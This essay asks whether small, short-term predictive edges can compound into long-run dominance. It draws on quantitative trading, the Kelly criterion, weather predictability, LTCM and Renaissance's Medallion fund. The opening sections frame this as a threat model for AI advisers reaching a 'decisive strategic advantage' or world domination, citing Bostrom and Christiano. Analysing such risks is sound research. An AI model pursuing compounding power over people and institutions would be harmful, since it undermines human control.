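# Can small, short-term predictive advantages compound into long-run dominance?

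## The question and the ideas it rests on

Quantitative trading firms use statistical forecasts to buy and sell securities, which they often hold for days, minutes or fractions of a second. Any single forecast is barely better than a coin toss, yet a few of these firms have grown very rich. Their record is the best-measured evidence on the wider question of whether someone who predicts only slightly further ahead or more accurately than the competition, and only over short periods, can come to dominate in the long run.

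The question matters for AI because a system that only predicts or recommends, while others decide and act, might still give its owner great power if its answers were good enough. Such a system is called an adviser. The term is broader than "oracle", which writers on AI use for a system that only answers questions.

A common objection is that the distant future is too unpredictable for advice to be decisive. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in certain physical systems, microscopic uncertainties, some of which no measurement can remove, grow until they make the forecast useless, and then no amount of intelligence helps. AI Impacts writes elsewhere that such predictions have a low skill ceiling. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the same argument about companies and countries, which contain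 many people who are themselves hard to predict. They expect forecasts to get worse the further ahead they look, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, and they conclude that AI's advantage will lie mainly in short tasks.

One reply is that all of this is true but does not settle the matter, because distant foresight may be unnecessary. An investor who earns 0.1 per cent per trading day and reinvests it will be about 29 per cent richer after a year of 252 trading days, and about twelve times as rich after ten years, without ever forecasting past the next day. We can call this the compounding thesis, the claim that small short-term advantages, repeated and built on one another, can achieve what people usually think requires long-range planning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the related point that the owner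 of a trustworthy oracle would ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. That seems right, but it leaves open how much such plans can earn, and for how long.

### Edge, horizon and dominance

An edge is the expected gain per bet, as a fraction of the stake, that comes from having a better forecast than the opponent's or the one implied by the price. A bettor who wins 51 of every 100 even-money bets gains 51 stakes and loses 49, so the edge is 2 per cent. The horizon is the time between a prediction and the event that settles it. A forecaster can have a large edge on events a day away and none on events a year away.

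Dominance means holding a share of wealth or power so large that rivals cannot reverse it. Because it depends on share, reaching it requires growing faster than everybody else, and continuing to do so. An investor who starts with a thousandth of the rivals' combined wealth and gains on them by 10 per cent a year needs about 72 years to draw level. At 30 per cent a year, it takes about 26 years. In both cases the edge has to last for decades, while rivals can see it and have strong reasons to take it away.

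The answer also depends on what is being dominated. A firm might dominate the trading of one kind of security and have no more say in how a country is run than any other rich company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean something much larger, a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", as a reader quotes him in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the first kind of dominance leads easily to the second. He thought governments or others were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize the world's resources unpunished. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive lead, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Under the compounding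 thesis, small advantages would slowly build into a decisive lead, so evidence that an edge led to dominance of one market supports only part of the thesis.

### A few terms from the market

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a security. Some orders execute at once at the best price on offer, while others wait for a stated price or better. The highest price a buyer is offering, the bid, is a little below the lowest price a seller will accept, the ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread. A market maker is a trader who quotes both prices continuously and hopes to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. A market maker risks losing money by trading with someone who knows where the price is going next.

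A correct forecast can be worth nothing because of the spread. Suppose a share has a bid of 99.99 and an ask of 100.01, and a trader knows that both will rise by 0.01 in the next minute. If the trader buys at 100.01 and sells a minute later at 100.00, the trade loses 0.01 per share even though the forecast was right. A market maker with the same knowledge can profit by being slower to sell and readier to buy during that minute. An edge therefore depends on the cost of acting on a forecast as well as on the forecast's quality.

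A return is the gain or loss over a period as a fraction of the money invested. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average, usually as a standard deviation over a year. The Sharpe ratio is the average return minus the risk-free rate (roughly, what short-term government debt pays), divided by volatility. A fund that averages 10 per cent a year when the risk-free rate is 4 per cent, with volatility of 15 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

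Traders care about this ratio because they can use leverage, which means borrowing to hold positions larger than their own capital. If they borrow at the risk-free rate, doubling a position doubles both its excess return and its volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. A strategy that earns 2 per cent above the risk-free rate with 1 per cent volatility would, at tenfold leverage, earn 20 per cent above it with 10 per cent volatility. A strategy with small, steady returns can therefore outperform one with larger but more erratic returns, provided that lenders keep lending and the returns really are steady.

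A hedge fund pools money from wealthy or institutional investors and charges them fees, typically a percentage of assets plus a share of profits. A proprietary trading firm trades its owners' money. The difference matters when testing for compounding, because a hedge fund can grow just by raising more money from outsiders, while a proprietary firm grows mostly from its own profits.

### Why past prices should be useless

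Economic theory gives a strong reason to expect that small predictive advantages won't last. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined a market as efficient if prices always incorporate all available information about future values. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition produces this efficiency. If a signal shows that a security will be worth more later, traders who see it buy, which pushes the price up until trading on the signal is no longer profitable.

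Fama distinguished versions of the hypothesis by the information they cover. In a weak-form efficient market, nobody can predict future returns from past returns or other market indicators such as trading volume, according to Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets*. The semistrong form extends this to all public information, and the strong form to private information as well. The weak form is the least demanding, and exceptions to it seem the hardest to find, because past prices are cheap and everyone has them. If a fall on Monday reliably meant a rise on Tuesday, traders would buy on Monday afternoon, which would move the rise to Monday and end the pattern.

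A firm that profited from past prices year after year would therefore contradict the weak form, but only if its returns exceeded fair payment for the risk it took. The hypothesis allows prices to drift upwards on average, since investors want payment for bearing risk. Judging whether a return is too high requires a model of fair payment, so any test of efficiency also tests that model. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. A pattern can also survive if it is smaller than the cost of trading on it, as in the example of the spread.

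Even so, the record of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is very hard to reconcile with market efficiency. The fund averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and the finance professor Bradford Cornell called it "the ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency, as reported in Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. A CFA Institute review of Gregory Zuckerman's book on the firm says more specifically that the weak form of market efficiency was violated, because price and volume movements did help to predict later prices. Competition probably removes most short-term predictability, but not all of it. How much remains and who can profit from it are empirical questions.

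### How far ahead forecasters can see the weather

The objection from unpredictability rests on sensitivity to initial conditions, or chaos, which scientists have measured best in weather. Meteorologists know the physical laws of the atmosphere well, but every forecast starts from a slightly wrong picture of today's weather, and the error grows. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In their early atmospheric model, errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, 64-fold in thirty days and about 260,000-fold in ninety. Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by only five days.

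In the real atmosphere, each further improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran physics-based models from almost identical starting states, and the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it implies a finite limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the instruments.

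Researchers still disagree about where that limit lies. Vonich and Hakim cite later estimates of between 15 and about 23 days, the highest being for averages of many slightly different forecasts. They got skilful results out to 33 days from GraphCast, an AI weather model, but only by using the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions. Nobody has shown how to find such starting conditions in time to be of use.

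The forecasts people receive lose skill sooner. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs an AI system beside its physics-based one. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI system's errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range, which extends to about two weeks. For the physics-based system, they report rising skill in the second week and a marginal trend in weeks three and four. The centre's advisers saw no robust gain yet in forecasting unusually warm summers or cold winters three to four weeks ahead. Seasonal forecasts showed modest skill in 2025.

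Newer AI work is trying to extend this boundary. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) shows some skill in week three over most of the globe, though on a short sample. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models have begun to rival physics-based ones at lead times of about a month, but physics-based forecasts are weak at that range. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that skill "drops precipitously" between two and six weeks ahead, and its correction method doubles a skill figure that was modest to begin with. Forecasts of the weather on a particular day several months away still have almost no skill.

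Some long-range predictions can still succeed. Beucler and colleagues stress that climate projection estimates how the statistics of weather will change over decades, not the weather on a given day. A forecaster can also improve within the limit without tracking every detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, with different time steps. The version with a one-day step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with a one-hour step stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. They attribute this to the coarser model learning how small, fast motions affect large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small errors.

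Markets show nearly the opposite pattern. According to the popular background to the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, there is no way to predict whether stock and bond prices will rise or fall over the next few days or weeks, but it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over several years. The likely reason is that prices move as soon as traders act on a forecast, whereas forecasting a storm does not change its course. A short horizon limits the errors that chaos causes, but competitors can still trade away a forecaster's advantage, so finance is a severe test of whether short-term edges can last. It is a lenient test in another respect, because financial bets settle quickly and a trader can repeat or reverse them at little cost. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop once and cannot switch two months later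 when the rain fails. For that farmer, a good forecast for tomorrow is a poor substitute for one that covers the season.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for the compounding thesis would be a firm that has a small, measurable edge per bet, reinvests its profits in the same strategy, and grows its wealth faster than its rivals for decades. A long winning streak alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the average every year, about ten would do so ten years running by luck. One would also want to rule out hidden risk and advantages unrelated to better prediction, such as cheap credit or early access to data.

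The most damaging evidence against the thesis would be that successful firms have to pay out their profits because additional capital earns nothing. A firm that makes 50 per cent a year on $10 billion, but cannot put more than that to use, will still be making $5 billion a year in twenty years' time. Its owners become very rich, but the strategy has stopped compounding. The thesis would also be weaker if edges regularly shrank once rivals noticed them, or if the best predictor of one decade were seldom the best of the next.

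Showing that predictive advantages can lead to dominance of a society would require a different kind of evidence. It would need to show that profits from prediction turn into control over things that rivals cannot simply buy back, tax or seize, and that the same adviser has an edge in fields where bets are few, slow to settle and hard to undo.

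## How slight edges add up and compound

A bettor with a small edge can make many bets of the same size, so that the gains add up while good and bad luck partly cancel out. The bettor can also raise the stakes as the winnings grow, so that the gains compound, which is faster but much more dangerous.

### Adding up

The best-known figure for a slight edge comes from Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance Technologies. Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021) reproduces a passage from Zuckerman's book on the firm in which Mercer says "We're right 50.75 percent of the time" and "You can make billions that way." The remark is second-hand, and Institutional Investor reports only that he "allegedly told a friend" this about Medallion's millions of trades. It is also hard to judge profit from a win rate without knowing how large the wins and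 losses are. The figure is still a convenient example if we assume that every bet is at even money.

On that assumption, the bettor wins an average of 50.75 stakes and loses 49.25 in every hundred bets, an edge of 1.5 per cent of the stake. In any single bet, luck affects the result far more than an edge of that size. But over N independent bets of equal size, the expected profit grows in proportion to N, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of N. The expected profit is therefore about 0.015 × √N standard deviations above zero.

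After 1,000 bets, the expected profit is about half a standard deviation, and the bettor has roughly a two-in-three chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets, the expected profit is 150 stakes with a standard deviation of 100, and the chance of being ahead is about 93 per cent. After 100,000 bets, the expected profit is 1,500 stakes with a standard deviation of 316, and the chance of a loss is about one in a million.

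Investment managers know a general version of this result as the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989. As Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005) state it in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, the law is approximately

information ratio = skill × √breadth.

The information ratio, a close relative of the Sharpe ratio, is a manager's average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. Skill here means the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0 for a useless forecaster and 1 for a perfect one. Breadth is the number of independent bets in a year. For even-money bets of equal size, skill equals the edge, so Mercer's figure corresponds to a skill of 0.015. With 10,000 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.015 × √10,000 = 1.5.

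A forecaster with a skill of 0.01 who makes 10,000 bets a year has an information ratio of 1, and so does one with a skill of 1 who makes a single bet. The formula is an approximation for weak forecasts, so it doesn't strictly apply to the second forecaster, whose perfect forecast would carry no risk. In a more realistic comparison, someone who bets once a month needs a skill of about 0.29 to match the first forecaster. Short horizons help because they allow more bets. A trader who makes one bet a day on each of 40 securities makes about 10,000 a year.

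### Correlated bets

Those 10,000 bets count as 10,000 only if they are independent. Suppose instead that every pair of bets has a correlation of r. The total then varies more widely, because when one bet loses, the others are slightly more likely to lose too. The number of independent bets that would carry the same risk is

effective bets = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With 10,000 bets and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the effective number of independent bets is about 99. The expected profit is still 150 stakes, but the standard deviation of the profit rises from 100 stakes to about 1,005, and the chance of being ahead falls from 93 per cent to about 56 per cent. More bets would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is 100 here.

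A correlation of 0.01 between any two bets is almost impossible to notice, and it can arise in many ways. Share prices move together when interest rates change, and forecasts that rest on the same data tend to be wrong at the same time. Kraut and colleagues found that when a manager's returns depend on influences common to many shares, the information ratio has an upper bound no matter how many shares the manager holds. A trader can remove part of a common influence with offsetting positions, for instance by buying one bank's shares and selling another's short. Selling short means borrowing a security and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less.

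Skill can also vary over time, which has much the same effect. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes estimating the ratio as average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill. If true skill is constant, measured skill varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the formula reduces to Grinold's. But if a forecaster's true skill averages 0.01 and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.02, the ratio cannot exceed 0.5, even with a million bets a year. I expect this problem to be common among advisers that make all their predictions with one model, since a flaw in the model affects every prediction at once.

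### Finding out whether an edge is real

People who bet often also find out sooner whether they have an edge. It takes about 17,800 bets for a 1.5 per cent edge to stand two standard deviations above zero. Someone who bets once every trading day needs about 70 years to make that many, while someone who makes 1,000 independent bets a day needs less than four weeks. The fast bettor can drop a bad method and try another while the slow one is still testing their first.

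When a trader tests many strategies, one of them will look good by luck. Among K useless strategies, the luckiest will typically stand about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above zero, where ln is the natural logarithm. A real edge of size m stands m√N above zero after N bets, so it is hard to pick out unless ln K is smaller than about m²N/2. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) derives a limit of this form that also allows for bets that overlap and market conditions that persist. Roughly, a trader looking for a 1.5 per cent edge can test about three strategies with records of 10,000 past bets, and about 77,000 strategies with records of 100,000.

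Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), the mathematician and hedge fund manager Edward Thorp compares two games in which the player's edge is 1.0 and 1.1 per cent. He finds that the better game needs two million bets of equal size to have an 84 per cent chance of having paid more. An adviser only slightly better than its closest rival may therefore need a very long time to pull ahead, even if both beat the market quickly.

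### The Kelly criterion

If a bettor always stakes the same amount, profits grow in a straight line. For wealth to compound, the bettor has to stake more as it grows, and must decide how much more.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before anyone else knows them, but with some errors. The gambler would maximise expected wealth by betting everything each time, but would almost certainly end up broke. With a 50.75 per cent win rate, a gambler who does this has about one chance in 880 of surviving ten bets. The average outcome is a gain of 16 per cent, but only because the rare survivor ends up with 1,024 times the original stake while everyone else has nothing.

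Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth, which grows in the long run at an average rate per bet of

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

where p is the probability of winning. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and hence f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly criterion for even-money bets, and it means staking a fraction of wealth equal to the edge. More generally, the criterion is to size bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

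When the edge m is small, the growth rate is about mf − f²/2. At the Kelly stake, where f equals m, it is about m²/2. The bettor with a 1.5 per cent edge should stake 1.5 per cent of wealth each time. The logarithm of wealth then grows by about 0.0001125 per bet, so doubling takes about 6,160 bets. Kelly proved that the highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A perfect tip on an even contest carries one bit and lets the gambler double his wealth with every bet, while a tip that is right 50.75 per cent of the time carries about 0.00016 bits.

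How long wealth takes to double depends on how often the bettor can bet. With one bet per trading day, doubling takes 24 years. With 10,000 independent bets a year, wealth roughly triples every year. A larger edge also shortens the time considerably, because growth depends on the square of the edge. In Thorp's example, a bettor who wins 53 per cent of the time, an edge of 6 per cent, doubles their wealth in about 385 bets.

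Thorp also tried the method with real money. In 1994 he put up $50,000 to test another man's sports betting system, with stakes based on the Kelly criterion and an edge of typically about 6 per cent. After 101 days and about $2 million in bets, the profit was $123,000. The model had predicted about $89,000, and Thorp attributed at least part of the difference to deliberately cautious estimates.

For investments whose value changes continuously, Thorp derives a similar result. The best amount of leverage is the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the variance of returns, and the growth rate it produces is

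growth = risk-free rate + (Sharpe ratio)² / 2.

A Sharpe ratio of 0.4 supports growth of about 8 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, and a ratio of 1 supports about 50 per cent, both in continuously compounded terms. If the benchmark is cash, the Sharpe ratio is the same as Grinold's information ratio, so growth above the risk-free rate is half the product of breadth and skill squared. Making twice as many bets doubles the growth rate, and doubling skill quadruples it. Halving the horizon doubles the number of bets, so it raises growth as long as skill falls by less than about 29 per cent.

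Few investors could tolerate betting the full Kelly stake. Annual volatility at that stake equals the Sharpe ratio, so a fund with a ratio of 1.5 would have volatility of 150 per cent a year. The strategy also often requires borrowing. For example, a bettor who places 1.5 per cent of their wealth on each of 100 simultaneous bets has staked 150 per cent of that wealth.

### Betting too much

The growth rate is mf − f²/2, so it peaks at the Kelly stake and falls to zero at twice that stake. Above that it is negative, and a bettor who keeps staking that much will almost surely be ruined, even though every bet is favourable. For an edge of 1.5 per cent, the results after 10,000 bets are roughly as follows.

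| Stake, as a share of wealth | Median final wealth, starting from 1 | Chance of ending below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (half Kelly) | 2.3 | 13% |
| 1.5% (Kelly) | 3.1 | 23% |
| 2.25% | 2.3 | 35% |
| 3% (twice Kelly) | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4.5% | 0.03 | 77% |

Every bettor in the table has the same 93 per cent chance of winning more bets than they lose. But someone who stakes 4.5 per cent of their wealth on each bet will probably end up with almost nothing, because a gain and a loss of the same percentage leave a person slightly poorer. A 4.5 per cent gain followed by a 4.5 per cent loss reduces wealth by 0.2 per cent, and this loss grows with the stake.

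Even a bettor who stakes the correct amount risks large losses along the way. Thorp calculates that a Kelly bettor has a 50 per cent chance of falling to half the starting wealth at some point, and a 10 per cent chance of falling to a tenth of it. With half the Kelly stake, the chance of falling to half is 12.5 per cent by his formula.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14 per cent edge. Full Kelly betting turned $1,000 into a median of $17,269. It ended with more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but with only $18 in the worst run. Half Kelly betting had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145, and it exceeded $100,000 in only one run.

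These figures assume that the bettor knows the edge, but in practice the bettor has to estimate it. Suppose the true win rate is 50.75 per cent and the bettor believes it is 51.5 per cent. The bettor will stake 3 per cent, twice the right amount, and wealth will stop growing. An estimate based on 10,000 past bets will be at least that much too high about one time in fifteen by chance alone.

Estimates of an edge are also more likely to be too high than too low. Thorp gives several reasons, including that a system's past success may come from data mining and that successful systems attract capital, which reduces their returns. Since betting too much does more harm than betting too little, he recommends staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly amount, an approach practitioners call fractional Kelly. If the estimate is right, half Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and volatility by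 half. If the true edge is half the estimate, half Kelly is the right stake.

Later work has given the practice a firmer basis. According to *Optimal Betting* (2025), earlier results suggest that a fractional Kelly bettor who knows the true odds behaves like a full Kelly bettor who has shrunk uncertain estimates towards a more cautious value. Li proves an upper limit on the fraction. The limit falls as a researcher uses up the information in the data by fitting and testing strategies. It reaches one half when all of that information is spent, and the right fraction may be lower still. However, *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) says that fractional Kelly moderates short-term risk but that losses from estimation error remain an open problem. It offers a solution that uses options, but only in a simplified market model.

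### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly criterion for decades, although he accepted the mathematics. His 1979 paper *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* concedes that the probability of a Kelly bettor beating him approaches certainty as the number of bets grows. He objected that a high probability of ending up ahead isn't what everybody wants.

Ziemba works through an example that Samuelson sent him in letters. In each period, a share is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its value, and cash earns nothing. Three investors value wealth differently. Dick values it by its logarithm, so he follows the Kelly criterion and keeps half his money in the share. Harriet is more cautious and keeps two ninths in it. Tom values wealth by its square root and puts in everything. A rise and a fall together bring Tom back to where he started,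 so his typical wealth never grows. But rare runs of luck make his average wealth more than double each period, and by his own standard the gamble is worth it. A longer game gives none of the three a reason to change strategy.

Kelly anticipated part of this when he wrote that his gambler uses logarithms because repeated bets multiply, not because of how the gambler values money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* develops the same idea, treating the logarithm as a measure of how fast one person's wealth grows over time rather than a description of taste. Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but denies that they make the criterion less useful.

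Samuelson's objection seems right to me as a point about how people should invest, but it weakens the compounding thesis less, because that thesis is about who ends up with the most wealth, not who is happiest with the gamble. Samuelson conceded that Kelly bettors very probably come out ahead of others who have the same opportunities, but denied that any finite number of bets makes this certain. The number needed to make it very probable can also be large. Thorp finds that with a 51 per cent win rate, a Kelly bettor leads someone who stakes half as much by only half a standard deviation after 10,000 bets, which is about a 69 per cent chance of being ahead. The lead reaches two standard deviations only after 160,000 bets.

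### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is the standard example of small edges combined with too much borrowing. John Meriwether, the former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994, with two Nobel prize-winners on its board. McGraw Hill's *Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM)* attributes much of the fund's success to convergence trades. When the prices of two closely related assets drifted apart, the fund bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one short, and waited for the gap to close. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *When Genius Failed*, a partner compared this to scooping up loose nickels.

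Small gains add up to a large return only with heavy leverage. The University of Houston's *Case Study* reports that at the beginning of 1998 Long-Term Capital Management had $5 billion of its own capital and had borrowed more than $125 billion. A loss of about 4 per cent on its assets would have wiped out that capital. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that most hedge funds reporting to the American futures regulator held assets worth less than twice their capital.

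The strategy worked for four years, and investors made a cumulative 182 per cent. The partners believed that their long and short positions would largely offset each other, leaving little net risk. In August 1998 the Russian economy collapsed, and in the crisis that followed the fund lost $4.4 billion, according to Algorithmics' *Lessons from Funds*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York coordinated a rescue in which a group of large banks put in new capital and took over the fund.

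Jorion (2000) concludes in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short stretch of history and concentrated its bets. Both mistakes are serious for a leveraged investor. The Kelly formula divides by the square of volatility, so an investor who underestimates volatility by half will take on four times the right amount of leverage. At that level, wealth shrinks fast. Trades that seem unrelated in calm markets can also lose together in a crisis, when many investors need cash at the same time. The fund then loses most of its independent bets just when it is relying on them.

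Leverage also took away the fund's ability to wait. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets explains that when prices move sharply, lenders' demands for collateral can leave a highly leveraged trader very little time to find cash. A fund that has to sell within days can't collect the profit on a convergence trade that takes a year to pay off.

Ziemba lists LTCM among the disasters he attributes to betting more than the Kelly amount. This is plausible, but nobody can check it exactly without knowing the fund's true edge. Some of the apparent edge may have been payment for bearing the risk of a crisis, and four good years could not have shown whether it was. Myron Scholes, one of the Nobel laureates on the board, also blamed excessive leverage, according to *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes*. Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance, thought LTCM's basic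 error was believing its models were the truth. He said Renaissance thought its own models captured only some aspects of reality.

### Restaking the winnings

Every growth rate above assumes that the bettor can always stake the same fraction of a growing fortune at the same edge. Kelly called the ability to reinvest profits essential to his theory. His example was a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return instead of maximizing the expected logarithm of his wealth, and his wealth will grow in a straight line.

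The same predictive edge produces far more wealth if stakes can grow with the bettor's wealth. Take a bettor with $1 million, an edge of 1.5 per cent and 10,000 independent bets a year, who starts by staking $15,000 at a time. If the stakes grow in proportion to wealth, the typical result is about $77 billion after ten years and $21 trillion after fifteen. If bets are capped at $15,000, the bettor makes about $2.25 million a year and has about $35 million after fifteen years.

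In real markets, traders cannot keep raising their stakes indefinitely, because large orders move prices against them and others compete for the same edge. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) asks why Medallion, given how fast it grows, has not become large enough to buy Saudi Arabia. Part of the reason is that Medallion pays out its profits instead of reinvesting them.

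## Medallion: a fund that predicted prices over short periods

Medallion is the flagship fund of Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker James Simons. It began trading in 1988, and no other quantitative fund is known to have earned such high returns for so long. Because the fund pays out profits, its owners' wealth has grown far more slowly than it would have by compounding at those returns.

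Renaissance publishes almost nothing about Medallion. Most of what outsiders know about its methods and returns comes from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book, which draws heavily on interviews with the firm's early employees. Official documents are more reliable but cover much less. The main ones are records from a US Senate investigation into how the fund borrowed money and regulatory filings about the firm's other funds.

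### How the fund trades

According to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020), Renaissance began in the early 1980s by painstakingly extracting prices from original paper records and adding what electronic data it could find. Zuckerman describes how one employee, Sandor Straus, collected prices from within the trading day when most investors kept only daily ones, and corrected the errors in them. Cleaning the data matters especially when the edge is small, because a single mistyped price looks like a sudden jump followed by a reversal, which is the sort of pattern a short-term trader hopes to find.

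Researchers then searched the data for patterns that often preceded price movements. A pattern had to be statistically significant and consistent over time, but it didn't need an economic explanation. Zuckerman writes that by 1997 the researchers lacked a full explanation for more than half of the signals they were finding. They traded many of these anyway, though they rejected patterns that seemed absurd. An economic explanation helps protect against patterns that arose by luck, but a firm that makes thousands of short bets needs that protection less.

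According to Zuckerman, Medallion relied on longer-term bets at first, and by April 1989 it had lost about 30 per cent from its peak. Simons then handed the trading to Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician who had once been John Kelly's assistant. Over about six months, Berlekamp and his colleagues rebuilt the system and cut the average holding period to about a day and a half. The fund gained 55.9 per cent the next year, according to investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020). The turnaround suggests that shorter holding periods helped, although Berlekamp's team changed much else at the same time.

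According to Zuckerman, the firm also combined its signals in one model instead of running a separate model for each market. A single model can apply patterns found in one market to another with a shorter history. It can also weigh every possible trade against every other, so that opposing signals cancel out before the firm pays to trade on them. The CFA Institute review describes an optimisation that ran several times an hour and sent out trades in many securities at once.

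Medallion holds thousands of small long and short positions. Accounts of how long it holds them differ somewhat. Institutional Investor, citing Zuckerman's book, reports that Medallion makes high-frequency trades but has also held positions for one or two weeks. According to the CFA Institute review, the fund typically holds positions for days or weeks, and Renaissance is not a high-frequency trader. Zuckerman calls it "mid-frequency trading". Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, thinks the bets are probably all about equally profitable, in which case being right slightly more than half the time would be enough to make money.

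Trading costs matter a lot when bets are small. Zuckerman describes how the researchers compared the prices their model had assumed with the prices they got, and used the difference to judge which trades were still worth making. Harvey guesses that the firm's execution "must be stellar". Cornell, the finance professor who saw Medallion as a counterexample to market efficiency, points out that trading costs are already subtracted from the fund's returns before fees.

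### Borrowing and the basket options

Zuckerman writes that Medallion typically held $12.50 of securities for every dollar of its own cash, and close to $20 when opportunities were especially good. Competitors, he writes, usually held about $7. If we take $12.50 as typical of the whole period, a return of 66 per cent on the fund's capital is about 5.3 per cent a year on the securities it held, ignoring the cost of borrowing. If Medallion replaced its whole portfolio once a week, it made about 0.1 per cent on each holding, and an extra trading cost of that size would have eliminated its profits.

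Part of the borrowing came through basket options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of a basket of securities. Deutsche Bank or Barclays would open an account in its own name and let Renaissance's computers direct the trading in it all day. Medallion paid the bank a premium, equal to a fraction of the account's value, for an option on whatever the account earned. After more than a year, Medallion would exercise the option and collect the profit as a single gain.

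The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2014 that these contracts allowed leverage of up to 20 to 1, because on paper each bank was trading for itself. An ordinary brokerage account would have allowed 2 to 1. The contracts also capped Medallion's losses at the premium, and the bank would bear any loss beyond that. Long-Term Capital Management had borrowed on a similar scale without this protection, and its positions could take a year to pay off, whereas Medallion could close most of its positions within days.

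The options also reduced investors' taxes. Americans pay a lower tax rate on profits from assets held for more than a year, and Medallion's investors claimed that rate on profits from trades that lasted a few days or less. The subcommittee found that the options sheltered about $34 billion of income over more than a decade and cut the investors' tax rate by as much as 20 percentage points. Renaissance executives told the senators that they used the options for reasons other than tax and complied with the law.

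The tax dispute with the US Internal Revenue Service ended in 2021. According to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*, current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, possibly the largest tax settlement in history, and Simons agreed to pay a further $670 million. City A.M.'s *Renaissance hedge fund execs to pay £5bn in back taxes* dates the disputed trades to between 2005 and 2015 and quotes a letter from the chief executive, Peter Brown, telling investors that the firm preferred a settlement to "risking a worse outcome" in court.

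Tax treatment cannot explain Medallion's returns, because funds report returns before their investors pay personal tax. The settlement also came to only about 7 per cent of the profits Medallion had made by 2018. Leverage helps explain the returns, since borrowing on this scale multiplied the return on the fund's own capital many times. Even so, Zuckerman's table of annual results shows returns of between 69 and 85 per cent before fees each year from 2016 to 2018, after the period the settlement covered.

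### The returns

From 1988 to 2018, Medallion returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after them. The difference is large because Renaissance eventually charged 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits, compared with 2 per cent and 20 per cent at a typical hedge fund. The fund never had a losing year before fees, and its only loss after fees was 4 per cent in 1989.

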